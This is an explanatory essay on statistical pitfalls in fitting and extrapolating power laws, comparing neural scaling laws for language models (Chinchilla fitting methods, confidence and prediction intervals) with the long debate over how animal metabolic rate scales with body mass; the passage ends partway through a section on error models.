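# Statistical pitfalls in fitting and extrapolating neural scaling laws

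## What a neural scaling law is and how one is fitted

A neural scaling law is a formula that gives a neural network's performance as a function of scale, meaning the size of the network, the amount of data it trains on, or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to the results of small training runs and use it to predict the results of larger ones. Most scaling laws consist of power laws, which have the form $y = a x^b$, where $b$ is called the exponent. A power law appears as a straight line of slope $b$ when both axes are logarithmic.

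Laboratories fit scaling laws because large training runs are expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It therefore cannot tune that model by trial and error, so it trains a scaling ladder, a set of runs of increasing size, and extrapolates from them. Together, the experiments now cost more than the final run, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

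The target model can be much larger than the models used to fit the law. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active at a time. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 13 involved training any model above 2 billion parameters. They also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a fitted law stays accurate.

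### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The usual measure of performance is the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that followed. The model's loss, $L$, is the average over a large text, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, about 14 percent, for the right token.

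$N$ is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run, and a common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another $4N$. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the approximation with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. Li and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail for models that process very long texts at once, because part of the computation then grows with the length of the text.

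### Two formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and proposed

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}.$$

The exponents $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ determine how fast the loss falls as parameters and tokens increase; their fitted values were 0.076 and 0.103. The constants $N_c$ and $D_c$ set the scale of each term, but they depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so their values have no fundamental meaning. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the formula becomes $L = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, a power law in which doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

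In this formula, how much an extra parameter helps depends on how much data there is. The predicted loss also tends to zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, which cannot be right for natural text, since even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, but saw no sign of the loss flattening in the range they tested.

Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor in and took the coupling out:

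$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss of a model with only $N$ parameters, even a perfectly trained one. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. $A$ and $B$ set their size, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, although a later reanalysis found errors in that fit. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that its inventors trained to test their conclusions.

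*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the Chinchilla form as arguably still the most popular choice. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) revisits the question of coupling. It raises the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a fitted power $k$ before adding $E$, so $k = 1$ gives the Chinchilla law. The fitted $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45 on two large sets of runs, but much closer to 1 on the original Chinchilla measurements.

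### The compute-optimal split

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget $C$ and wants the lowest loss. A larger model leaves fewer tokens to train it on, because $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this into the Chinchilla law leaves a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The first variable term falls with $N$ and the second rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero, and multiplying it through by $N$ gives

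$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B \left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta} = \beta B D^{-\beta}.$$

In words, the gain from making the model one percent larger exactly offsets the harm from training it on one percent less data. There is only one such point, since the reducible loss at fixed compute is strictly convex in $\log N$, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

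So $N^* \propto C^{a}$ with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the optimal model size and amount of data grow at the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If they differ, that number scales as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

Substituting $N^*$ into $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $D^*$ into $B/D^{\beta}$ gives two terms that are both proportional to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The reducible loss along the optimal path is therefore a pure power law in compute.

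For the published Chinchilla values, that exponent is about 0.154. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) warns against comparing it with exponents for the total loss, because a pure power law fitted to the same data, with no $E$, has an exponent of about 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues also found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, using a formula with no $E$. The threefold difference arises mostly because the first exponent describes the loss above $E$, while the other two describe the total loss.

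### Three ways to estimate the split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent $a$ in three ways, which later papers number Approach 1 to Approach 3.

Approach 1 uses the lower envelope of the training curves. Each model size, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, had four training runs of different lengths. Each run's curve was smoothed and interpolated to give its loss at any amount of compute. The run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute provided a value of $N$ and of $D$. Power laws fitted to these values gave $a = 0.50$.

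Approach 2 fixes the compute first. For each of nine budgets, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, they trained models of many sizes, choosing the number of tokens so that each run used the whole budget. Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives a U-shaped IsoFLOP curve. They fitted a parabola in $\log N$ to each curve and took its lowest point as $N^*$. A straight line fitted to the nine values of $\log N^*$ against $\log C$ had slope $a = 0.49$. The method needs no difficult optimisation, but it recovers only how the optimum changes with compute, not the full loss formula. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the method's users.

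Approach 3 fits all five parameters of the Chinchilla law at once, to the final losses of all the runs. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the fitted one. Here it is $r = \log \hat{L} - \log L$, where $\hat{L}$ is the loss from the formula, so a residual of 0.01 means an error of about one percent. The best parameters are those that minimise the sum, over all runs, of the Huber loss:

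$$H_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta,\\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fit penalises small residuals by their square, as ordinary least squares does, and large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few failed runs cannot pull the whole curve towards them. Hoffmann and colleagues set $\delta = 10^{-3}$, so the penalty becomes linear above an error of only 0.1 percent. With larger values of $\delta$, the formula followed the runs that used the least compute too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. The sum of these penalties has many local minima, so they started the optimiser from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result, which gave $a = 0.46$.

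Kaplan and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.73 from a separate formula in parameters and training steps. Later work traced the disagreement to details of training and counting. When compute increases tenfold, the optimal model becomes about 5.4 times as large under an exponent of 0.73 and about 3.2 times as large under an exponent of 0.50. For the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the new estimates of the optimal size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used that budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task.

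### A worked example

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to 240 of the original runs, whose losses they recovered from a published figure. They obtained $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. At 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the optimum under these values, the formula gives:

| $N$ | $D$ | $C = 6ND$ | $A/N^{\alpha}$ | $B/D^{\beta}$ | $L$ |
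|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | $2\times10^9$ | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.44 |
| $10^9$ | $2\times10^{10}$ | $1.2\times10^{20}$ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| $10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{11}$ | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |

Given $E$, we can calculate the last row from the first two. From the first row to the second, compute grows a hundredfold and the reducible loss falls from 1.62 to 0.71, or 0.44 times its earlier value. (The exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ is 0.178 here, and $100^{-0.178} = 0.44$.) If compute grows a hundredfold again, the reducible loss falls to 0.31, and adding $E$ gives a total loss of 2.13.

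Without $E$, the fit to the same two losses, 3.44 and 2.53, is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line reaches 1.86 at the third scale and 1.37 after another hundredfold increase in scale, which is well below the irreducible loss. Two points are not enough to determine whether the fit with $E$ or the one without it is right.

### Bootstrap, confidence interval, prediction interval

Measured losses are noisy, so repeating all the runs would give somewhat different fitted parameters. The bootstrap estimates this variation without new runs. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 points at random from their 240, putting each back before the next draw, so some runs appeared several times and others not at all. They refitted the formula to this resampled set and repeated the procedure 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives a standard error for each parameter: 0.02 for $\alpha$ and for $\beta$,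 and 0.03 for $E$.

A confidence interval turns such a spread into a range for the parameter. For $E$, two standard errors on either side of the estimate gives roughly 1.76 to 1.88. This is called a 95 percent interval because, over many repetitions of the procedure, 95 percent of the intervals would cover the true value if the assumptions hold.

A forecaster wants a range for the loss of one new run, and that is a prediction interval. For a straight line fitted to $n$ points, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives it as

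$$\hat{y}_h \pm t\,\sqrt{s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_h-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right)},$$

where $\hat{y}_h$ is the height of the line at the new point $x_h$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the observed $x_i$, $s^2$ estimates the variance of the noise, and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on the chosen percentage and on $n$. The confidence interval for the height of the line is the same expression without the 1. That 1 is the noise of the new run itself, so the prediction interval is always wider and no amount of data can shrink it to zero. The last term makes both intervals widen away from the centre of the data.

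Penn State says the formula applies only if the relation is linear and $x_h$ lies within the scope of the model. Either condition may fail when forecasting a run far larger than any on the ladder, and the formula does not account for the line bending at larger scales.

### Three uses that need different accuracy

How much this matters depends on what the law is used for. Li and colleagues distinguish two uses, finding the best ratio of data to parameters and predicting performance. Czech and colleagues add a third, comparing architectures, datasets and training strategies.

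Moderate errors in splitting a compute budget between model size and data raise the loss only slightly. In the worked example, halving the model size and doubling the data at the middle budget raises the loss by only 0.018 nats, because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. The error looks bigger when measured in compute, since a well-split run could reach the same loss with about 13 percent less.

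The same 0.018 nats matters when comparing two recipes, because a new recipe that saves 13 percent of compute would produce a gap of about this size at that scale. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed at roughly 0.02. The comparison depends on the order of the two recipes at the target scale rather than the absolute loss, so an error that affects both ladders equally cancels out. However, the recipes may not rank the same way in small models. Lourie and colleagues, for instance, tested where to place the normalisation layers of a transformer and found that one placement gained its advantage as models grew.

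Forecasting the loss of a much larger run is the most demanding use of a scaling law, because the predicted loss itself has to be right, including $E$. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) says that the Chinchilla law was meant for choosing the ratio of parameters to tokens, and reports that the law's forecasts deteriorate as the gap in compute between fitted and predicted runs widens. Videau and colleagues write that frontier laboratories mostly avoid the two-variable formula for this purpose and fit loss against compute alone, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. That fit must still predict the loss accurately. At the largest scale in the worked example, an error of 0.03 nats is 1.4 percent of the loss, but it changes the estimate of the compute needed to reach that loss by a factor of about 1.7.

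## The long dispute over metabolic rate and body mass

Physiologists have argued since the nineteenth century over the exponent of the power law relating an animal's metabolic rate to its mass. The proposed law is $B = cM^b$, where $M$ is body mass and $B$ is the basal metabolic rate, the power used by a resting, fasting animal at a comfortable temperature. The two favoured values of $b$ are 2/3 and 3/4. If both versions give the same rate for a 20-gram mouse, their predictions for a 4-tonne elephant differ by a factor of 2.8.

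Researchers refitted much the same measurements for decades and kept getting different exponents. The reasons are now fairly clear, and most are not specific to animals.

### From the surface law to Kleiber's law

The exponent 2/3 originally came from a theoretical argument. A warm animal loses heat through its surface, so it should produce heat in proportion to its surface area. Among bodies of the same shape and density, surface area grows as $M^{2/3}$. In 1883 the nutritionist Max Rubner tested the idea on seven dogs weighing between 3 and 31 kg. *A Sceptics View* (Hulbert, 2014) reports that the smallest dog used about 2.5 times as much energy per kilogram as the largest, but all seven used between 1,036 and 1,212 kilocalories a day per square metre of skin. Rubner fed the dogs during the measurements and kept them at about 15 °C, so these were not basal rates. Real animals also differ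 in shape, and Hulbert cites direct measurements in which the surface area of mammals and birds grew with exponents from 0.65 to 0.73.

Kleiber (1932), in *Body Size and Metabolism*, challenged the surface law with 13 data points, from a dove to a steer, and found an exponent of 0.74. That same year, Samuel Brody and a colleague found 0.734 for mammals and 0.64 for birds. Brody rounded his figure down to 0.7. Kleiber rounded his up to 3/4, partly because $M^{3/4}$ is easy to work out on a slide rule, by cubing the mass and taking the square root twice. The 3/4 exponent became known as Kleiber's law.

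Some of the later support for the law was circular. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, found 32 artificial entries in Brody's influential 1945 table of 67 mammals. Brody had calculated most of these from earlier empirical equations and adjusted a few for the animals' activity. A 1960 study by Hemmingsen, which later authors often cited as evidence that the law holds throughout biology, shows a line of slope 0.73 through 15 mammals. Hemmingsen chose that slope because Kleiber and Brody had already established it, rather than fitting it to the data. A similar problem remains in a large modern data set. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* that the rates for its heaviest animals, whales bigger than an orca, are estimates that were extrapolated from smaller species.

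### One steep line or many shallower ones

In 1982 the physiologist A. A. Heusner argued that the 3/4 exponent was a statistical artefact. According to Agutter and Wheatley's *Metabolic Scaling* (2004), he put the exponent within any single mammalian species at about 0.67. On this view, small and large mammals lie on parallel lines of that slope, with the large ones on a higher line, so a single line fitted to all of them is steeper than the separate lines. Feldman and McMahon replied in a 1983 paper whose title states that the 3/4 exponent "is not a statistical artifact".

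A later calculation by Wieser suggests that the two sides were partly describing the same thing. He wrote the law as $B = a_n M^{0.66}$ and found that the coefficient $a_n$ rises with size as $M^{0.09}$, which makes $B$ proportional to $M^{0.75}$ overall. Heusner could therefore keep his exponent of 2/3, but he then had to explain why the coefficient grows with body mass. Ilker and colleagues raise the more practical objection that the species within one of Heusner's groups differ in adult mass by no more than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to establish any power law.

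### A theory that gives exactly 3/4

In 1997 West, Brown and Enquist proposed a physical explanation for the exponent. They modelled the blood supply as a branching network that reaches every part of the body, wastes as little energy as possible and ends in capillaries of the same size in every species. They assumed that metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries and body mass to the volume of the network.

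The exponent comes from the way vessels shrink at each branching. Suppose every vessel splits into $n$ smaller ones. For the branches to fill the body, their length must shrink by a factor of $n^{-1/3}$, and for the total cross-section to stay constant, their radius must shrink by $n^{-1/2}$. The volume of a vessel is proportional to its length times its radius squared, so it shrinks by

$$n^{-1/3} \times n^{-1} = n^{-4/3}.$$

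Capillaries have a fixed size, so an animal with $n$ times as many of them needs one more level of branching, and its largest vessel has $n^{4/3}$ times the volume. In a large network, the total volume is proportional to that of the largest vessel. Mass therefore grows as $B^{4/3}$, so $B$ grows as $M^{3/4}$.

Dodds and colleagues found mistakes in the original derivation. The branching rules were supposed to follow from minimising energy loss, but for pulsing blood the equations imply vessel walls of negative thickness, and a reasonable repair gives an exponent of 6/7. The exponent is 3/4 if one simply assumes the branching rules. Still, Glazier (2022), in *Variable Metabolic Scaling Breaks the Law*, writes that belief in the 3/4 law peaked between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, partly because of the network theory.

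### The reanalyses disagree

Dodds and colleagues took Heusner's compilation of 391 mammal species and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, first for small animals only and then with a rising upper limit on mass:

| Heaviest animal allowed | Species | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 276 | 0.662 |
| 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 |
| 32 kg | 371 | 0.675 |
| 100 kg | 381 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 kg | 390 | 0.707 |
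| 3,670 kg | 391 | 0.710 |

Adding the 34 largest species, less than a tenth of the sample, raised the exponent from 0.668 to 0.710. A line fitted to those 34 alone had a slope of 0.877. Kleiber's 13 points showed a similar difference, with an exponent of 0.667 for the five below 10 kg and 0.754 for the eight above. For the full set of mammals, Dodds and colleagues could reject both 2/3 and 3/4 as the exponent.

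Others kept looking for a single value. White and Seymour (2003) analysed 619 species from 19 orders and reported an exponent of 2/3 in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*. Savage and colleagues (2004) defended 3/4. The review *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* lists three further papers that accepted neither value, and calls the search for a single value futile.

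Part of the disagreement was over which measurements to include. In *Allometric scaling of mammalian metabolism*, White and Seymour (2005) reported an exponent of 0.686 for strictly basal rates, 0.675 after adjusting all species to one body temperature, and 0.712 for resting rates that did not meet the basal conditions. Sieg and colleagues (2009) also observed that large reanalyses had become more common just as the publication of new measurements on mammals had fallen to pre-1960 levels.

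The confidence intervals did not reveal the problem. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, gives the 95 percent interval for the exponent in White and Seymour's data, before any temperature adjustment, as 0.674 to 0.701, which is narrow enough to exclude both 2/3 and 3/4. But the calculation assumes a straight line, and the interval would stay narrow even if that shape were wrong.

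Painter then divided the same species by mass. The slope was 0.652 below 0.2 kg, 0.718 between 0.2 and 10 kg, and 0.902 above 10 kg. The intervals for the lightest and heaviest groups, 0.613–0.692 and 0.706–1.10, do not overlap.

### Kolokotrones and colleagues fit a curve

Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, made the bend the main result. They used a compilation by the zoologist Brian McNab, restricted to reliable measurements of adults under basal conditions, and left out the orca because so heavy an animal might dominate the fit. For the remaining 636 species they added a squared term to the straight line:

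$$\log_{10} B = b_0 + b_1 \log_{10} M + b_2 (\log_{10} M)^2.$$

With mass in grams and power in watts, the estimates were $b_0 = -1.5078$, $b_1 = 0.5400$ and $b_2 = 0.0322$. If the true relation were a power law, $b_2$ would be zero. The estimate of $b_2$ had a standard error of 0.0053, so it lies about six standard errors from zero. The probability of so large a value arising by chance is about $9\times10^{-10}$.

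The quadratic explained 96.1 percent of the variance in $\log B$, barely more than the 95.8 percent explained by the straight line. Body mass varies so much among mammals that a straight line accounts for nearly all the variance, leaving little for curvature to explain. The difference was clearer in the residuals, which showed that the straight line fitted badly for both small and large mammals.

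Body temperature also affects metabolism, so the authors added a temperature term, using temperatures they found in the original papers for 447 species. The squared term remained, with a coefficient of 0.0294. In this version, the local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given mass) rises from 0.57 for the smallest animals to 0.87 for the largest. Curvature also appeared in two other compilations and remained after corrections for habitat, food and shared ancestry. Painter had earlier found squared coefficients of 0.038 in Heusner's data and 0.030 in White and Seymour's.

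### How the mass range sets the exponent

If the true relation is a quadratic in $x = \log_{10} M$, we can work out what a straight-line fit will find. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $\log B$ divided by the variance of $x$, which gives

$$\text{slope} = b_1 + 2 b_2\,\bar{x} + b_2\,\frac{m_3}{s^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of $x$ in the sample, $s^2$ is its variance and $m_3$ is its third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness. The first two terms are the slope of the curve at the mean log mass. The last is a correction for samples that have a long tail on one side.

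The fitted exponent depends on which animals are sampled. With the coefficients for 636 species, and ignoring the correction, a sample centred on 93 grams gives 2/3 and one centred on 1.8 kg gives 3/4. Kolokotrones and colleagues used the mean, variance and skewness of each sample to predict the exponents that eight earlier analyses should have found, and concluded that curvature was a major cause of the historical disagreement. One of the eight used a version of Savage's data averaged within mass classes. This averaging gives a class with a few large species as much weight as one with a hundred rodents, which moves the centre of the sample upward.

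The formula predicts Kleiber's exponent less well. His animals ranged from 0.15 to 679 kg, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 10 kg, where the quadratic has a slope of 0.80, whereas he found 0.74. This is a weak test because he had thirteen data points, some of them for birds, but curvature probably does not explain every published exponent.

### Curvature of the wrong sign

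The network theory also predicts a curve, because 3/4 is exact only for an infinitely large animal. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) made this point in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, and complained that neglect of it had left people arguing at cross purposes. For real animals the theory gives

$$M = c_0 B + c_1 B^{4/3},$$

with both coefficients positive. The second term comes from the large vessels, where blood pulses. The first comes from the small vessels, where flow is smooth and the best branching rule is different. Under that rule every level of small vessels holds the same volume, and the theory puts a fixed number of these levels next to the capillaries, so their total volume is proportional to $B$.

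The first term makes up more of the total in small animals, so $B$ is nearly proportional to $M$, while the second term dominates in large ones. The local exponent should therefore start closer to 1 and fall towards 3/4 as mass increases, but in the data it starts below 2/3 and rises.

Kolokotrones and colleagues kept the theory but tried moving the boundary between pulsing and smooth flow. The predicted curve bends in the observed direction if the boundary lies either a fixed number of branchings from the heart or a fixed fraction of the way along the network. The second version fits nearly as well as the quadratic. This change may be right, and they call for a more detailed calculation to find out. But the theory can produce either sign of curvature depending on where the boundary lies, so matching the observed sign afterwards gives it little support.

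An asymptotic exponent is also hard to refute, because any measured slope that differs from 3/4 can be attributed to finite size unless the theory predicts how large the difference should be and in which direction. The 1997 model predicted both, so the data could count against it.

### Predicting an elephant

An Asian elephant of 3,672 kg shows how much the shape matters. Its mass in grams has a logarithm of 6.565. A straight line fitted to the logarithms is $\log_{10} B = -1.719 + 0.728 \log_{10} M$, so

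$$\log_{10} B = -1.719 + 0.728 \times 6.565 = 3.060,$$

or about 1,150 W. The quadratic gives

$$\log_{10} B = -1.5078 + 0.5400 \times 6.565 + 0.0322 \times 6.565^2 = 3.425,$$

or about 2,660 W. Kolokotrones and colleagues plotted the measured elephant, which they had not used in the fit, and it lies close to the quadratic curve. They report that both the elephant and the orca need the squared term for a correct prediction. Two formulas that differed by 0.3 percentage points of explained variance thus differ by a factor of 2.3 on an animal outside the fit. The extrapolation was not a long one, since by the temperature-corrected coefficients the local exponent reaches 0.87 at roughly half a tonne, about an eighth of the elephant's mass.

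The quadratic's success at 3.7 tonnes does not make it reliable at 100 tonnes. Its slope, $b_1 + 2b_2\log_{10}M$, grows without bound as mass increases. Once the slope passes 1, doubling an animal's mass more than doubles the energy it needs. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggested that this might limit the size of animals, since their temperature-corrected fit reaches a slope of 1 at around 100 tonnes, about the mass of a blue whale. They also warned that the unbounded slope might reflect the shortage of data on large animals. That caution seems right, because the coefficients of their other fit, to all 636 species, give a slope of 1 at only 14 tonnes.

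The physicist David MacKay objected that nothing in physics or physiology would favour a quadratic. Deeds, Savage and Fontana (2011), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling: A reply to MacKay*, answered that he had confused statistical models, which characterise data, with physical models, which explain them. They had used the squared term to test for curvature, so it did not need a physical meaning. This is a good defence of the test, but not of the argument about blue whales, which needed a reason to believe the curve beyond the last data point.

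### Curves with a limit

A sum of two power laws also bends upward on logarithmic axes, and its slope has a ceiling. Painter gives a short proof. The local exponent of a sum is the average of the exponents of its terms, weighted by each term's share of the total. As mass grows, the term with the largest exponent takes a larger share, so the slope rises towards that exponent and never passes it. (The Chinchilla law is a sum of this kind, with $E$ as a term whose exponent is zero.)

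Painter took the two exponents from measurements of organs and tissues instead of fitting them to metabolic rates. Brain, skin and gut lining gave 0.57, and muscle, bone and similar tissues gave 0.86. The resulting formula has only two free coefficients, and it fitted about as well as a quadratic with three. Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, proposed different exponents on different grounds:

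$$B = aM + bM^{2/3}.$$

The first term is the energy that cells use, and the second is the heat lost through the surface. The fit to McNab's data gave $a = 0.0016$ and $b = 0.079$, with mass in grams and $B$ in kilojoules per hour.

Ballesteros and colleagues compared the formulas by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises by 2 for each parameter, so lower is better. The power law scored −1220, the two-term model −1264 and the quadratic −1271. They describe their two-term model as fitting as well as the quadratic with one parameter fewer, though the quadratic scored slightly better. Both scored much better than the power law.

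At ordinary sizes all three formulas give similar answers:

| Mass | Straight line | Quadratic | Two-term model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.10 W | 0.12 W | 0.11 W |
| 1 kg | 2.9 W | 2.5 W | 2.6 W |
| 3,672 kg | 1,150 W | 2,660 W | 2,150 W |
| 100 t | 12,700 W | 74,600 W | 49,200 W |

The elephant's metabolic rate is evidence against the straight line, but it helps much less in choosing between the two curves, because individual species scatter widely around any fit. A good fit does not establish the mechanism either, since Painter's exponents and those of Ballesteros and colleagues imply different ceilings, 0.86 and 1. There is no measurement to compare with the curves at 100 tonnes, because the orca is the largest animal whose basal rate anyone has measured directly.

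### Related species

Ordinary regression treats each species as independent evidence, but closely related species resemble each other because they inherited the same physiology, so two kinds of mouse are not independent tests of how mass affects metabolism. Rodents made up 179 of Heusner's 391 species. Phylogenetic regression accounts for shared ancestry by assuming that the errors of two species are more strongly correlated the more recently they shared an ancestor.

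Griebeler and Werner (2016), in *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*, compared straight-line and quadratic fits for 519 mammals, using a version of AIC corrected for small samples, and favoured straight lines. When the models included temperature but did not correct for ancestry, the quadratic scored 22.7 points better than the line. When they also corrected for ancestry, the quadratic scored 32.9 points worse, and the line had a slope between 0.67 and 0.75.

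There are two reasons to doubt this reversal. First, the authors had to leave out ten orders, including the elephants and the whales, where curvature has its largest effect, because they lacked temperatures or family trees for them. Second, the quadratic scored 32.9 worse than the straight line, which should not be possible. A quadratic includes the line as the special case $b_2 = 0$, so its best fit cannot be worse than the line's, and the penalty for one more parameter is only about 2. Perhaps the algorithm failed to find the best quadratic, as it failed to converge for several other models in the same table, or perhaps the likelihoods behind the scores were not comparable. Kolokotrones and colleagues had also run their own phylogenetic regression, in which the squared term remained significant.

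The point about independence holds even if this result is wrong. When related species share their deviations, 519 species carry less information than 519 independent measurements, so ordinary standard errors are too small.

### 3/4 as an average

Some defenders of the 3/4 exponent now treat it as a central tendency around which particular groups vary. Glazier, who rejects the law, counted 358 studies from 1900 to 2019 that documented significant variation in the exponent and 22 that supported a universal 3/4. This count is weak evidence on its own because it gives small, noisy studies the same weight as large ones. He has more persuasive evidence against the claim that the variation is only noise, from a survey of 642 fitted relationships within animal species. The exponent differed significantly from 0.75 in 50.2 percent of them, and in 88.5 percent of those that covered at least 2.5 orders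 of magnitude in mass. If the true value were always 0.75, better data should not produce more rejections.

An average slope of 3/4 may still describe many groups taken together fairly well, but it helps little in predicting any one group, because that prediction depends on the group's own slope at the size in question.

Ilker and colleagues report that the debate continues in 2026. In the modern data they plot, the exponent is 0.73 for mammals, 0.66 for mammals under 10 kg, and 0.66 for birds. Across all life, from bacteria to whales, metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass (an exponent of 1). They conclude that a single power law for all of biology is too reductive, but power laws remain useful approximations within particular groups.

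### Animals and training runs

The fitted slope depends on the sampled range in a scaling ladder just as it does in the metabolic data. If the relation between loss and scale is curved, a straight line fitted to the ladder estimates the slope near the ladder's centre. Small runs take little compute, so ladders tend to have many of them, much as a table of mammals has many rodents. The target lies beyond the largest runs, where data are sparse. As with the elephant, a high proportion of explained variance does not show that the prediction for the target will be accurate.

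Heusner's argument also has a counterpart in neural scaling. If a laboratory tunes its larger models more carefully than its smaller ones, each level of tuning may have its own line, and a single line fitted to all the models will mix the effect of size with the effect of tuning.

Data points from training runs are not always independent, even though the runs have no shared ancestry. In Approach 1 of Hoffmann and colleagues, for instance, many of the fitted points came from the same run. Runs that share a dataset, code and learning-rate settings may also share an error. Resampling such points one by one, as if they were independent, would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

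The two cases differ most in measurement. Researchers spent several months training one orca to rest under a hood over its blowhole so that they could measure its basal rate. Ilker and colleagues report that, for mammals and birds, direct measurements of heat differ by up to about 40 percent from the usual estimates based on oxygen consumption. Griebeler and Werner's residual errors imply that a typical species lies 40 to 50 percent from the fitted curve. In a training run, the experimenter sets the number of parameters and tokens exactly, and changing the random seed usually moves the loss by less than one percent. A bend that takes hundreds of species to detect among mammals could therefore be detected with far fewer training runs.

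A laboratory can also choose its sample by spacing its models evenly on a logarithmic scale, changing one setting while holding the others fixed, and repeating a run that looks wrong. With enough money, it can train the larger model and compare its loss with the forecast. Biologists have to work with the species that exist, few of which are very large, and they cannot breed a 100-tonne land mammal to find out which curve is right.

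## What fitting a straight line to logarithms assumes

Most exponents in the metabolic dispute came from fitting a straight line by least squares to the logarithms of mass and metabolic rate, then taking the slope as the exponent. This procedure assumes that the relation is a power law and that the scatter around it has a particular form. From 2008, biologists argued about the form of the scatter too.

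### Additive and multiplicative error

A power law with additive error is

$$y = a x^b + \varepsilon,$$

and a power law with multiplicative error is

$$y = a x^b e^{\varepsilon}.$$

In both models, $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every $x$. A typical measurement therefore differs from the curve by the same number of watts for a mouse as for an elephant if the error is additive, and by the same percentage if it is multiplicative.

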